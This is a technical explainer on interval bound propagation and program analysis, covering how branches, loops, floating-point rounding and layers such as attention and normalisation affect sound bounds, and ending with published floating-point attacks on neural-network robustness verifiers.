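On the widest box, the program's bound is exact and the network's is 99 times too wide. The network's bound is loose because of the dependency problem. Both units receive the same x and their large outputs nearly cancel, but IBP bounds each unit separately. Once the box is narrower than 0.002, the second unit is inactive throughout the box and IBP gives the exact range, which shrinks in proportion to the box's width.

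If the network's slope is k instead of 1000, its bound is narrower than the program's for every w below 2/k. A steeper network needs a smaller box, but a small enough box exists for every k. The program's bound stays at least as wide as the jump, however small the box around the jump is.

This difference can disappear on a real computer, which can't make boxes arbitrarily small. Just above 1, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. If a network rises from 0 to 1 with slope 10¹⁶, starting at x = 1, it reaches 1 before the next double-precision number. A box that contains both x = 1 and that next number gets a bound at least 1 wide, just as it would at a jump.

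### What splitting still achieves

Splitting the input confines the jump to a small part of it, though no split removes the jump. If we split [−1, 1] into 1,001 equal parts, only the middle one contains zero, and the step program has a bound of width zero on each of the other 1,000.

With several inputs, the jump usually lies along a curve or surface. Take the program that returns 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 1 and 1 otherwise, on the unit square, and cut each side into N equal parts. The box in column i and row j, both counted from 0, gives x₁ + x₂ the interval from (i + j)/N to (i + j + 2)/N. The test is undecided if this interval contains 1 and also something smaller, which happens when i + j is N − 1 or N − 2. That makes N + (N − 1) = 2N − 1 undecided boxes:

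- 19 of 100 for N = 10
- 199 of 10,000 for N = 100
- 1,999 of 1,000,000 for N = 1,000

The share of boxes that are undecided falls roughly like 2/N, but their number grows, and each one still has a bound of width 1.

No straight line passes through the interior of more than 2N − 1 boxes. To enter a new box, the line has to cross one of the 2(N − 1) grid lines inside the square, and it can cross each of them only once. *Cells in the box and a hyperplane* (Bárány and Frankl, 2020) extends the count to d inputs. A flat surface passes through at most about V · N^(d−1) of the N^d boxes, where V depends only on d. V is 2 for two inputs, 9/4 for three and 8/3 for four, and it lies between √d and √(2d). For three inputs, *Piercing the chessboard* (2021) gives the upper limit (9/4)N² + 2N + 1, which is 22,701 of 1,000,000 boxes for N = 100, or about 2.3%.

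Suppose we can write one input on a curved surface as a function of the others, with Lipschitz constant S. The boxes form columns in the direction of that input. Within one column, the surface rises or falls by at most S times the height of a box, so it meets at most S + 2 of the column's boxes, including those it only touches. There are N^(d−1) columns, so the undecided share is at most (S + 2)/N. A sphere needs several such pieces, which increases the constant but leaves the rate at 1/N.

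The share doesn't fall for every function. *Lebesgue's criterion for Riemann integrability* (2016), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, contains a theorem that gives its limit. On a domain of volume 1, the average width of the tightest bounds over the grid tends to the integral of the oscillation (or its upper integral, if it has no ordinary one) as the grid gets finer. A program that returns 0 or 1 has oscillation 1 on the boundary between its two regions and 0 elsewhere, so the limit is the volume of that boundary, which is zero if the boundary is a smooth surface. But the function that returns 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones has oscillation 1 everywhere, so splitting never narrows the bounds on any box.

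Even a function with jumps in every interval can have an average bound width that goes to zero as the grid gets finer. One function in the notes jumps by 1 at 1/2, by 1/2 at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, by 1/4 at the 16 odd multiples of 1/32, and so on. Every box in any grid contains some of these jumps, so no box has a bound of width zero. But only finitely many jumps are larger than any given size, and a fine grid confines those to a small share of the boxes.

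### Properties that stay unproved

Suppose a program returns −1 if x < 0 and 1 otherwise, and we want to prove that its output is never between −1/2 and 1/2. The property holds for every input, but a sound output interval for a box around zero must contain −1 and 1, and therefore everything between them. If we cut the input range [−1, 1] into equal parts, we can prove the property on all but one of them, however finely we cut. The unproved part is about 0.002 wide with 1,001 parts and about 0.000002 wide with 1,000,001.

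We can prove that the output is at most 1 without any splitting, because the bound on the whole box is [−1, 1]. The two properties differ in which outputs they allow. If the allowed outputs form a closed interval, such as everything up to 1, and all the program's outputs lie in it, then so does the smallest interval containing those outputs. The tightest bound therefore proves the property, with or without jumps, though an analyser may compute a looser one, for example when two tests in the program depend on the same input. If the allowed outputs have a gap and the program takes values on both sides of it within a box, no interval bound on that box can prove the property.

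The gap is a problem only because intervals include everything between their ends. A set of outputs, like the sets of labels that Zhou and colleagues use, must contain −1 and 1 to be sound, but it can leave out the values between them. With the set {−1, 1}, we can prove that the output is never between −1/2 and 1/2, even on a box around the jump.

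## Which branching programs keep wide bounds, and what do program analysers do about it?

The step program keeps a wide bound because its two branches return different values where the test switches from true to false. If the branches agree there, the output is continuous and the bound can shrink with the box. Some continuous programs still keep wide bounds, because interval analysis doesn't track how two tests are related or bounds a loop too loosely.

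### Branches that agree at the boundary

Kearfott (1996), in *Interval Extensions of Non-Smooth Functions for Global Optimization and Nonlinear Systems Solvers*, writes every if-then-else as one function, χ(s, q, r), which returns q if s is negative and r otherwise. Here q and r are the results of the two branches, and the test x < 1 becomes s = x − 1. Given interval bounds S, Q and R, the interval version of χ returns Q if S lies entirely below zero, R if S lies entirely above zero, and the join of Q and R otherwise.

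Kearfott's *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization* gives the example of a program that returns x² if x < 1 and 2x − 1 otherwise. Both branches return 1 at x = 1. On a box of width h centred there, x² has the bound [1 − h + h²/4, 1 + h + h²/4] and 2x − 1 has the bound [1 − h, 1 + h]. The join is [1 − h, 1 + h + h²/4], which has width 2h + h²/4. For h = 0.1, the join is [0.9, 1.1025], while the true range is [0.9025, 1.1].

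The bound shrinks because the branches have the same value where s is zero. If the box contains such a point, Q and R both contain that shared value, so they overlap. The join of two overlapping intervals is no wider than the sum of their widths, so if the branches have interval extensions with constants L₁ and L₂, the join has constant L₁ + L₂. Kearfott accordingly describes the extensions built from χ as first-order.

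Bounds from the χ rule can still be loose, because the rule doesn't narrow x to the values that reach each branch. For the absolute value, which is χ(x, −x, x), it gives [−2, 2] on [−1, 2] instead of the true range, [0, 2]. Kearfott's early experiments with χ alone produced such overestimates, so he gave the absolute value and the maximum their own interval rules.

A kink, where the slope changes suddenly, also rules out the faster convergence of the mean value form. The slope of |x| is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so its bound is [−1, 1] on every box around zero. On [−h/2, h/2] the mean value form gives [−h/2, h/2], which is too wide by h/2, so the excess shrinks only in proportion to h. Interval Newton methods, which repeatedly narrow an interval around a root, slow down for the same reason. Kearfott ran one on |x² − x| − 2x + 2, whose slope changes from −3 to −1 at the root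 x = 1. Each step cut the interval to between a quarter and two fifths of its previous width, whereas on a smooth function the width typically shrinks roughly to its square.

A loose bound on the test can be worse, because the analyser may evaluate both branches on a box that doesn't reach the boundary. Suppose a program returns 0 if x² − 2x + 1 < 0 and x − 1 otherwise. The test expression equals (x − 1)², so it is never negative and the program always returns x − 1. The two branches agree at x = 1, the only point where the expression is zero. On [1.1, 1.11], the lower end of the natural extension is 1.21 − 2.22 + 1 = −0.01, so the analyser joins 0 with [0.1, 0.11] and returns [0, 0.11], which is 11 times as wide as the range. On [1.01, 1.0101], the bound is [0, 0.0101], which is 101 times as wide. On such boxes, the bound's width shrinks like the square root of the box's width, so the convergence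 is no longer first-order. Writing the test as (x − 1)² < 0 removes the problem.

### Branches that disagree at the boundary

The same test can make one variable jump and leave another continuous. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, give a small program that sets y to x + 2 if x ≤ 2 and to x otherwise, and sets z to x² in both branches. At x = 2, y drops from 4 to 2, while z is continuous. For the reason given in the previous section, no sound interval for y can shrink to zero width around x = 2, but an analyser may be able to prove that the test causes no jump in z.

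Such jumps can be bugs. Goubault and Putot cite the case of an F-22 fighter that almost crashed in 2007 after crossing the international date line, because of a discontinuity in how its software treated dates. They also analyse a model of a car's transmission that looks up a pressure in a table. At a speed of 14, the pressure is 1,000 if the measured angle is 34 and 0 if it is 35. With a measurement error of up to 1 in both inputs, their analyser bounds the error in this pressure by 1,000.

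### Two tests on the same input

A program can compute a smooth function even though its intermediate values jump. Suppose a program sets a to 1 if x ≥ 0 and to −1 otherwise, sets b by the same test, and returns a · b. The output is always 1, because a and b always have the same sign. On any box that contains zero and negative numbers, both tests are undecided, so a, b and their product all get the bound [−1, 1]. The excess width is 2 however small the box is, whereas for the step program it is zero.

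This is the dependency problem again. The join of [−1, −1] and [1, 1] records which values a can take but not which x produces each one. Interval multiplication then treats a and b as independent, so it allows a = 1 with b = −1.

In *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, Rival and Mauborgne describe a version that occurs in real code. A program sets sgn to −1 if x < 0 and to 1 otherwise, then computes x/sgn. The result is |x|, but an interval analyser bounds sgn by [−1, 1], which contains zero, so it reports a possible division by zero.

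A whole algorithm can be robust even when its individual branches are not. Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, call a program robust if a small change of input changes the output only slightly. Conditionals and while-loops are not robust in general, so a line-by-line proof often fails. Their method instead checks global properties of a loop, and they apply it to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The length of the shortest path is the smallest of many sums of edge lengths. If each edge changes by at most δ and no path has more than m edges, this length changes by at most mδ. The algorithm's comparisons can still flip, and the route it picks can change completely.

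In *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm*, Boussu, Kosmatov and Védrine (2024) tested a Thales program that finds low-cost paths across a grid with an algorithm related to Dijkstra's. They ran it ten times with a tool that rounds each arithmetic result up or down at random. The paths had between 300 and 324 points, but their costs averaged 0.3922 with a standard deviation of only 0.0003. With ordinary rounding, the path cost was 0.3933, several standard deviations above the average but within 0.3% of it.

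### Loops and widening

A loop that always runs k times is a chain of k steps, so the constants multiply as they do in a formula. Darulova and Kuncak (2014), in *Towards a Compiler for Reals*, use this for loops without branches. For one variable, if each pass multiplies an existing error by at most K and adds a rounding error of at most σ, an initial error λ grows after k passes to at most

K^k · λ + (1 + K + … + K^(k−1)) · σ.

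If the number of passes through a loop depends on the input, every pass begins with a test that can be undecided. For example, a loop that subtracts 1 from x while x ≥ 1 returns just under 1 for an input just under 1, but 0 for an input of 1. The output jumps at every positive whole number.

The analyser's work on a loop must also terminate. It searches for an interval that contains the variable's starting values and that another pass through the loop doesn't enlarge. Such an interval contains every value the variable can have at the start of any pass. Joining the results pass by pass may never produce one. If i starts at 0 and each pass adds 1, the joins are [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on.

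*Widening*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces the join with an operation that extrapolates. Rival and Mauborgne state that the result must contain both operands and that any sequence of widenings must stop growing after finitely many steps. When an endpoint moves outward, the simplest widening sets it to infinity.

Suppose i is a whole number that starts at 0, and a loop adds 1 to it while i < 100. Widening [0, 0] with the result of the first pass gives [0, ∞), which further passes don't enlarge. The analyser can then run the loop body once more without widening. The test narrows i to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and the join with the starting value is [0, 100]. The loop ends only when i ≥ 100, so i is exactly 100 afterwards.

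This repair depends on a test that limits the variable. A loop that replaces x with x/2 + 1 and runs n times, where n is another input, has no such test. For n = 3, the output changes by an eighth of any change in x, and if x starts at 1 it ends at 1.875. Widening moves the upper end of the interval to infinity after one pass. An extra pass doesn't lower it, because half of infinity plus 1 is still infinite, so the bound on x is [1, ∞) however narrow the starting interval is.

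An analysis with widening may not even be inclusion isotonic, so a smaller box can get a wider bound. Let the loop replace x with the smaller of x + 1 and 2, any number of times:

- From [0, 2], one pass gives [1, 2]. Neither end has grown, so the bound is [0, 2].
- From [0, 1], one pass also gives [1, 2]. The upper end has grown from 1 to 2, so widening gives [0, ∞).

An extra pass fixes this particular case. The result is sound either way, because the final interval contains the starting values and everything a further pass produces.

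Astrée, an analyser for embedded C programs, widens bounds through a series of preset thresholds instead of jumping straight to infinity. With thresholds 1, 10 and 100, its analysis of the loop that replaces x with x/2 + 1 reaches the interval [1, 10]. The next pass gives [1.5, 6], which lies inside [1, 10], so the analysis stops with a finite bound. That bound still depends more on the thresholds than on the width of the input.

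### Keeping the paths apart

The join causes the looseness in the a · b and sgn examples, so an analyser can postpone it. *Trace partitioning* keeps a separate set of intervals for each path the program could have taken to the current line, and merges them later. For x/sgn with x in [−5, 5], one set has sgn = −1 and x negative, and the other has sgn = 1 and x in [0, 5]. In both cases the division is never by zero and the quotient lies in [0, 5], so joining them gives [0, 5], the exact range of |x|.

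Rival and Mauborgne built this into Astrée and ran it on embedded control programs. The analyser raises an alarm for each operation it can't prove safe. The table covers their newer family of programs, with and without partitioning.

| Lines of C | Alarms with partitioning | Alarms without | Hours with | Hours without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 0 | 443 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 226,000 | 0 | 5,402 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
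| 400,000 | 0 | 7,524 | 10.1 | 9.5 |

All the alarms raised without partitioning were false, since the partitioned analysis proved the same programs safe. The partitioned analysis didn't consistently take longer, despite being more precise. Rival and Mauborgne suggest this is because looser intervals go through more widening steps before they settle and leave more tests undecided, which gives the analyser more branches to follow. Partitioning used up to about 20% more memory.

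Another remedy is a *relational domain*, which stores constraints between variables as well as an interval for each. For example, suppose a program returns y − x if x < y and x − y otherwise, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The test x < y narrows neither input's interval, so interval analysis gives [−2, 2] for each branch. An octagon domain, which records bounds on sums and differences of pairs of variables, keeps the constraint y − x > 0 in the first branch and x − y ≥ 0 in the second, so it gives [0, 2] for both.

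Octagons don't help with sgn because they describe convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. A convex set that contains x = −5 with sgn = −1 and x = 5 with sgn = 1 also contains x = 0 with sgn = 0. Rival and Mauborgne note that a domain for remainders can rule out sgn = 0, because −1 and 1 are odd and 0 is even. For Boolean flags, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues list a domain in Astrée that links each flag to the values of other variables.

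### Cutting the box at the test point

With Kearfott's rule, cutting the input box where the test changes its answer can leave both halves undecided, as happens when [−1, 1] is cut at zero for the test x < 0. The half [0, 1] contains no negative number, so the program always takes the second branch there, but the rule returns R only when S lies wholly above zero, and here S touches zero. A sharper rule that returned R whenever the lower end of S is at least zero would decide [0, 1]. The half [−1, 0] would stay undecided because it includes the endpoint 0, as in the previous section.

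The same endpoint can make trace partitioning fail. In the a · b program, x < 0 on the path where a = −1. If the analyser stores this as the closed interval [−1, 0], it again cannot decide the second test, x ≥ 0, so b and the product both get [−1, 1]. The analyser must exclude zero, either by storing a half-open interval or by keeping the condition x < 0 and discarding any path that also requires x ≥ 0.

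Machine numbers allow a cleaner split at zero. One box can end at the last number below zero, which is −1 for whole numbers and the negative number closest to zero for floating-point numbers, and the next box can begin at zero. No input then lies in both boxes or between them, and the test has the same result throughout each box. This works for a test that compares one input with a constant. The boundary of x₁ + x₂ < 1 is a slanted line, so some box always straddles it.

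### Unstable tests

Rounding creates a small version of the same problem at every test on computed numbers. In *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018), Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues call a test *unstable* if rounding changes its outcome for some input. On such an input, the program takes a different branch than it would in exact arithmetic, and if the two branches give different values, the error in the result is about as large as the jump between them.

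In Goubault and Putot's program with the test x ≤ 2, the machine's value of x may be too large by a small amount u. Then, if the true x is 2, exact arithmetic gives y = 4 and the machine gives 2 + u. The two computations take different branches only if the true x lies between 2 − u and 2. The earlier version of their analyser, Fluctuat, assumed that the branches were always the same and printed a warning when it couldn't verify this. The new version finds the inputs for which the branches can differ, bounds the gap between the two results on those inputs alone, and adds that bound to the error.

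For a square-root routine adapted from industrial code, with inputs from 1 to 2 and an input error of up to 0.001, the old analysis bounded the output error by about 0.0005. This was wrong, since at x = 2 one branch returns 1.4142 and the other 1.4375. The new bound is 0.039, which covers the gap of 0.023. For a routine that interpolates between table values, where neighbouring pieces meet, Fluctuat bounded the output error by 0.000036 for an input error of 0.00001, which shows that the branches there are harmless.

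Loop exit conditions are tests too. Goubault and Putot analysed a program that refines an estimate of a square root until two successive estimates are nearly equal. In exact arithmetic, it always stops after six passes for inputs from 16 to 16.002. In single precision, some inputs in this range make it run forever.

More precision makes unstable inputs rarer without making the jump smaller. *Satire* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) illustrates this with a program that returns 0.1 · x₁ if x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10 and 0.2 · x₂ otherwise, for inputs from 0.1 to 5. The tool of the same name loosens each test by its rounding error, so it treats both branches as possible in a strip around the boundary. The strip is 6 × 10⁻⁶ wide in single precision and 10⁻¹⁴ wide in double precision, but the bound on the jump is 0.99 in both cases. This bound is loose because 0.99 is the largest gap between the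 two formulas anywhere in the input range, while the gap is at most about 0.62 on the circle where the program switches branches.

Tirpankar and colleagues then analysed 24 branching programs and compared the bounds with the largest jump they observed in 10 million random tests of each. Four of them are:

| Program | Bound on rounding error | Bound on jump | Largest observed jump |
|---|---|---|---|
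| Interpolator | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 225 | 11.25 |
| Squared distance to a segment | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 318 | 7.1 |
| Barycentric coordinates | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.8 | 0.93 |
| Ray tracing | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 88 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Satire gave no finite bound for two of the 24 programs. For the other 22, every rounding bound was at most 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ and every jump bound was at least 0.02, so a single unstable test can cause far more error than all the rounding within a branch. The observed jumps were below 0.001 in 12 programs, and in three more, random testing found no unstable input. The true worst-case jump lies between the observed jump and the bound. Testing can miss it because random inputs rarely land in the thin strips where a test is unstable, and the bound can be far too large, as in the example with the circle.

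In *On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013), Darulova and Kuncak note that each path can be analysed separately if the program is known to be continuous. Otherwise, their method bounds the gap between the exact result on one branch and the machine result on the other, and accepts the program if the bound meets the precision the user asked for. Some tools do not bound this gap. NumFuzz, a type system described in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025), bounds the error of a conditional only if both computations take the same branch.

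Titolo and colleagues change the program instead. Suppose the original test is e ≤ 0 and the rounding error in e is at most ε. The new program takes the first branch if e ≤ −ε, takes the second if e > ε, and otherwise returns a warning. They proved in the proof assistant PVS that whenever the new program returns no warning, it takes the same branches as exact arithmetic would. They applied the method to a NASA program that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted region. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) extends the method to generate the floating-point program directly from one written for real numbers.

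### The number of paths

Each undecided test can double the number of paths, so 20 of them in a row can produce 1,048,576 paths. A verifier that splits a neural network by whether a ReLU unit is active faces the same doubling. A test that is decided on the whole box adds no path, so an analyser usually has fewer paths to follow on smaller boxes.

Analysers limit the computation by choosing which paths to separate and by merging them early. In the 400,000-line program, Astrée marked 2,802 of 17,562 conditionals for partitioning and merged the paths again when the distinction was no longer needed. Rival and Mauborgne report that an earlier framework without merging needed computation exponential in the number of conditionals and loops. Following every path separately took too much computation for even one pass through the main loop of any of their programs. However, once the analyser has merged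 two paths, any later step that depends on the difference between them gets the loose bound again.

Even a single input can leave many tests undecided. Boussu and colleagues analysed one test case of their path-finding program, with rounding as the only uncertainty, and found 351,296 unstable branches along one path. The program divides coordinates by the grid spacing and rounds down to find the right cell, so a point on a grid line falls exactly on the boundary of a test. The first unstable branch came from dividing 0.5 by 0.005. The machine's result is 100, but the stored spacing is slightly more than 0.005, so the exact quotient is just below 100 and rounds down to 99.

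Their tool took 114 minutes to follow four paths, and they estimate that following all of them would take 2^351,296 × 114/4 minutes. The branches all come from five places in the source code, which loops execute repeatedly, so they are adding merges around those places. After a merge, the analyser stores the cell number as "100 if b is true, otherwise 99", which keeps both values without following two paths to the end of the program. This took 12,000 lines of new code, and in 2024 they had not yet finished applying it to the path-finding program.

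## Do real neural networks meet the Lipschitz condition?

A network built from affine layers and ReLUs meets the condition on every box. Networks with attention or normalisation, which include most language models, meet it only if the box is bounded and no denominator inside the network can reach zero. Two further difficulties are that classifiers return labels, which jump from one value to another, and that real computers round their results.

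### Layers with a fixed constant

In interval bound propagation (IBP), an affine layer multiplies the vector of input radii by |W|. If no input radius exceeds r, the radius of output i is at most r times the sum of row i of |W|. The layer's constant is therefore the largest row sum of |W|, and a box with equal sides attains it. In the small ReLU network from the first section, every row sum is 2 in both layers and the ReLU's constant is 1, so the product is 2 · 1 · 2 = 4, the constant we found earlier.

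Other common layers also have a constant that doesn't depend on the box:

- **Convolution:** an affine map that applies the same small filter at every position. Its constant is the sum of the filter's absolute weights, or the largest such sum if there are several output channels. The filter (−1, 2, −1) has constant 4.
- **ReLU and max:** 1. The maximum of several intervals runs from the largest lower end to the largest upper end. If interval i has the largest upper end, the result starts no lower than interval i does, so it is no wider.
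- **Tanh and sigmoid:** 1 and 1/4, their steepest slopes. Both functions are increasing, so their interval versions are exact.
- **Batch normalisation after training:** an affine map that subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored number s, so its constant is 1/s times any learned scale.
- **Residual connection:** a layer that returns x + g(x) has constant 1 plus the constant of g.

By the composition proof, any finite chain of these layers has a finite constant, although the next section shows how large it can become.

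### Attention

Attention combines information from different positions in a sequence, such as the words of a text. The network computes a query, a key and a value at each position, all affine functions of the vector there. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values.

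The softmax in attention is Lipschitz with constant 1/2. Each weight rises with its own score and falls with the others, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range. The two products, query times key and weight times value, cause the difficulty. Since w(XY) is at most |X| · w(Y) + |Y| · w(X), the widening factor grows with the size of the operands. For example, x · x has width 2rh + h² on [r, r + h], so no single constant works for every r.

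*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. For example, suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and c, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. Both scores for the first position are 0, so both weights are 1/2 and its output is c/2. If the first number changes from 0 to a small t, that output changes by about (1/2 + c²/4) · t. The rate is 25.5 for c = 10 and 2,500.5 for c = 100, and it grows without limit as c increases.

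If the starting box is bounded, so is every operand, and the composition proof gives one Lipschitz constant for all the boxes inside the starting box. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice, because a network's input space is finite and therefore bounded. The constant can still be large. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

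The dependency problem loosens the bound here because interval arithmetic does not use the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two positions both have the value 10 and both weights lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The output is exactly 10, but the interval bound is [4, 6] + [4, 6] = [8, 12].

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. With two entries, the first output is 1 if the first entry is larger and −1 if it is smaller, so the layer behaves like the step program, with a jump wherever the entries are equal.

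Implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. Let t be half the difference between the two entries. The first output becomes t/√(t² + ε), which is continuous and has a steepest slope of 1/√ε. For ε = 0.00001, a common choice, that slope is about 316. If both entries lie in the same interval of width 0.01, the output ranges from about −0.85 to 0.85. At width 0.0001, it ranges from about −0.016 to 0.016.

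The natural extension can have a much larger constant than 316. By the rule for reciprocals, the division alone can widen an interval by a factor of up to 1/ε, or 100,000. If the interval computed for the standard deviation over the starting box has a lower end of at least 1/2, the factor is at most 4.

The interval bounds also depend on how the program computes the variance. Some programs use the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For two entries in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds this by [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The interval still contains negative values after adding ε, so the square root is undefined. Summing the squared deviations from the mean avoids this, because the interval rule for squares never gives a negative number.

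### Finite depth is not enough

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, present ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input box to tighten its bounds. They justify the splitting by stating that any deep network with a finite number of layers is Lipschitz. This is true of the networks ReluVal handles, which are built from affine layers and ReLUs.

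Their proof that the ReLU has constant 1 contains a small slip. For an interval [a, b], they argue that

max(b, 0) − max(a, 0) ≤ max(b, 0) − a ≤ b − a.

The second step fails if b is negative, but the ReLU then returns [0, 0], which has width zero, so the constant of 1 still holds.

Other networks must have finite depth, and each layer must be Lipschitz on the intervals it receives, as in the composition proof. A single layer with a square-root activation has finite depth but isn't Lipschitz, and the same is true of attention on unbounded inputs and layer normalisation without ε.

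Gründler and colleagues prove a weaker result for activations that satisfy only w(F(X)) ≤ C · w(X)^γ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Each hidden layer applies the power γ again. With γ = 1/2, as for the square root, and three hidden layers, the guaranteed output width is proportional to w(X)^(1/8), so the input box must be 256 times narrower to halve it. Some layers are discontinuous by design, for example when a network rounds its activations to a few levels (quantisation) or sends an input only to the highest-scoring of several sub-networks (hard selection). If a box straddles such a jump, any sound bound on the layer's output must be at least as wide as the jump, however narrow the box is.

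### Labels jump, but scores don't

A classifier's last step picks the label with the highest score. This step is a branch whose output jumps at the boundary between classes, so verifiers bound the scores instead. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard subtract the highest score among the other classes from the score of the correct class. Barring ties, the network returns the correct label exactly when this score gap is positive. Computing the gap takes only a maximum and a subtraction, so if the bounds on the scores have constant L, the bound on the gap has constant 2L.

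Suppose the gap is g > 0 at some input. On a box of width w around that input, the bound contains g and has width at most 2L · w, so its lower end is at least g − 2L · w, which is positive when w < g/(2L). The verifier can therefore certify some box around every input that the network classifies correctly without a tie, though the box may have to be smaller for inputs closer to the decision boundary.

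A box that touches the decision boundary contains an input where the gap is zero, so no sound lower bound on the gap can be positive. For example, if the scores are x and 1 − x, the gap for the first class is 2x − 1. On [0.6, 0.7] the gap lies in [0.2, 0.4], which proves the label. The scores tie at x = 0.5, so we can't certify [0.5, 0.6], where the gap lies in [0, 0.2]. If we cut [0.5, 0.6] into 1,000 equal parts, we can certify all of them except the one that starts at 0.5.

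Bounds on the gap still shrink on boxes that contain the boundary, so we can prove a slightly weaker property there, for example that the gap never falls below −0.01.

### The network that runs

All these constants assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, often in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The computer rounds a real-valued input before using it, so the graph of the network's output against that input is a staircase. Two neighbouring inputs can produce outputs that differ by a fixed amount of rounding error, so *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats the running network as not Lipschitz. Strictly, some constant exists because there are only finitely many single-precision inputs, but it can be extremely large because neighbouring inputs near zero are about 10⁻⁴⁵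 apart.

Jia and Rinard observed the effect directly. They changed one pixel of an image by at most 0.000001 and plotted the change in the scores. No ReLU switched between active and inactive, so the plot would have been a straight line in exact arithmetic, but the actual scores fluctuated irregularly.

Interval bounds stay sound despite such errors if the computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, which is called *outward rounding*. In single precision, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Ordinary rounding turns 1 + 0.00000001 into 1, so subtracting 1 gives 0 instead of 0.00000001. Outward rounding gives [1, 1.00000012] and then [0, 0.00000012], which contains the correct result. Wang and colleagues use outward rounding in ReluVal and report that some of the supposed counterexamples from an earlier verifier, Reluplex, were artefacts of rounding.

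Bounds computed this way can also cover rounding errors in the running network. Rounding to nearest gives either the rounded-down or the rounded-up value, so the result of each operation stays inside the outward-rounded interval. This holds only if the bounds and the network use the same precision and the same operations in the same order, so bounds in double precision don't cover a network that runs in single precision. Jia and Rinard note that faster convolution algorithms, which use different operations, can also invalidate the guarantee.

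Outward rounding sets a floor on the width of the bounds. Instead of L · w(X), the width is at most about

L · w(X) + r,

where r is the total width added by rounding and doesn't vanish as the box shrinks. For (1 + x) − 1 in single precision, the bound on [0, h] is about [0, 0.00000012] for every positive h up to 0.00000012. Once w(X) is well below r/L, further splitting barely helps.

Zhou and colleagues use interval arithmetic with as many digits as they choose, which lowers the floor and lets them make r as small as they like. Their bounds then apply to the network in exact arithmetic, and a single-precision copy can still produce outputs outside them.

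### Attacks on verified networks

Some verifiers ignore rounding, and Jia and Rinard exploited this in MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier. In exact arithmetic, a complete verifier would always either prove a property or find a counterexample. Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its label. They then used the verifier to find the most damaging permitted change, and tried adding random noise of about 0.0000002 per pixel until the running network returned a different label.

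They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, with five ways of computing the convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of them with the fastest but least accurate convolution method. The attack needed images almost exactly at the limit of what was provable, so it doesn't show that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) instead built networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes because of rounding.

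Looser verifiers have some slack that might absorb the rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that doesn't propagate boxes. It multiplies the allowed change in the input by a Lipschitz constant for the score gap and checks that the gap is larger than the result. A machine-checked proof covers this certifier, but only for exact arithmetic. Murray still found pairs of inputs that refuted its certificates for all three networks tested:

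- in half precision, at distances of about 0.0004 to 0.009
- in single precision, at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶
- in double precision, at distances of about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

Certificates used in practice allow changes of 0.14 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance. At those sizes, Murray's search found no wrong certificate for any ordinary test image on the normally trained networks.

Someone who controls the weights can produce wrong certificates at those sizes. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier's constants stay the same. But single-precision numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the output layer accumulates large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to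 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a permitted change that altered the label. The same method produced 204 wrong certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on colour photographs.

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its own Lipschitz constant and adds new error. The certifier requires the score gap to exceed the Lipschitz term plus two rounding terms, one for the original input and one for the worst nearby input. This certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted.

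The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certifies in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the rounding terms.

| Data set | Ignoring the network's rounding | Covering it | Covering it, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
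| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

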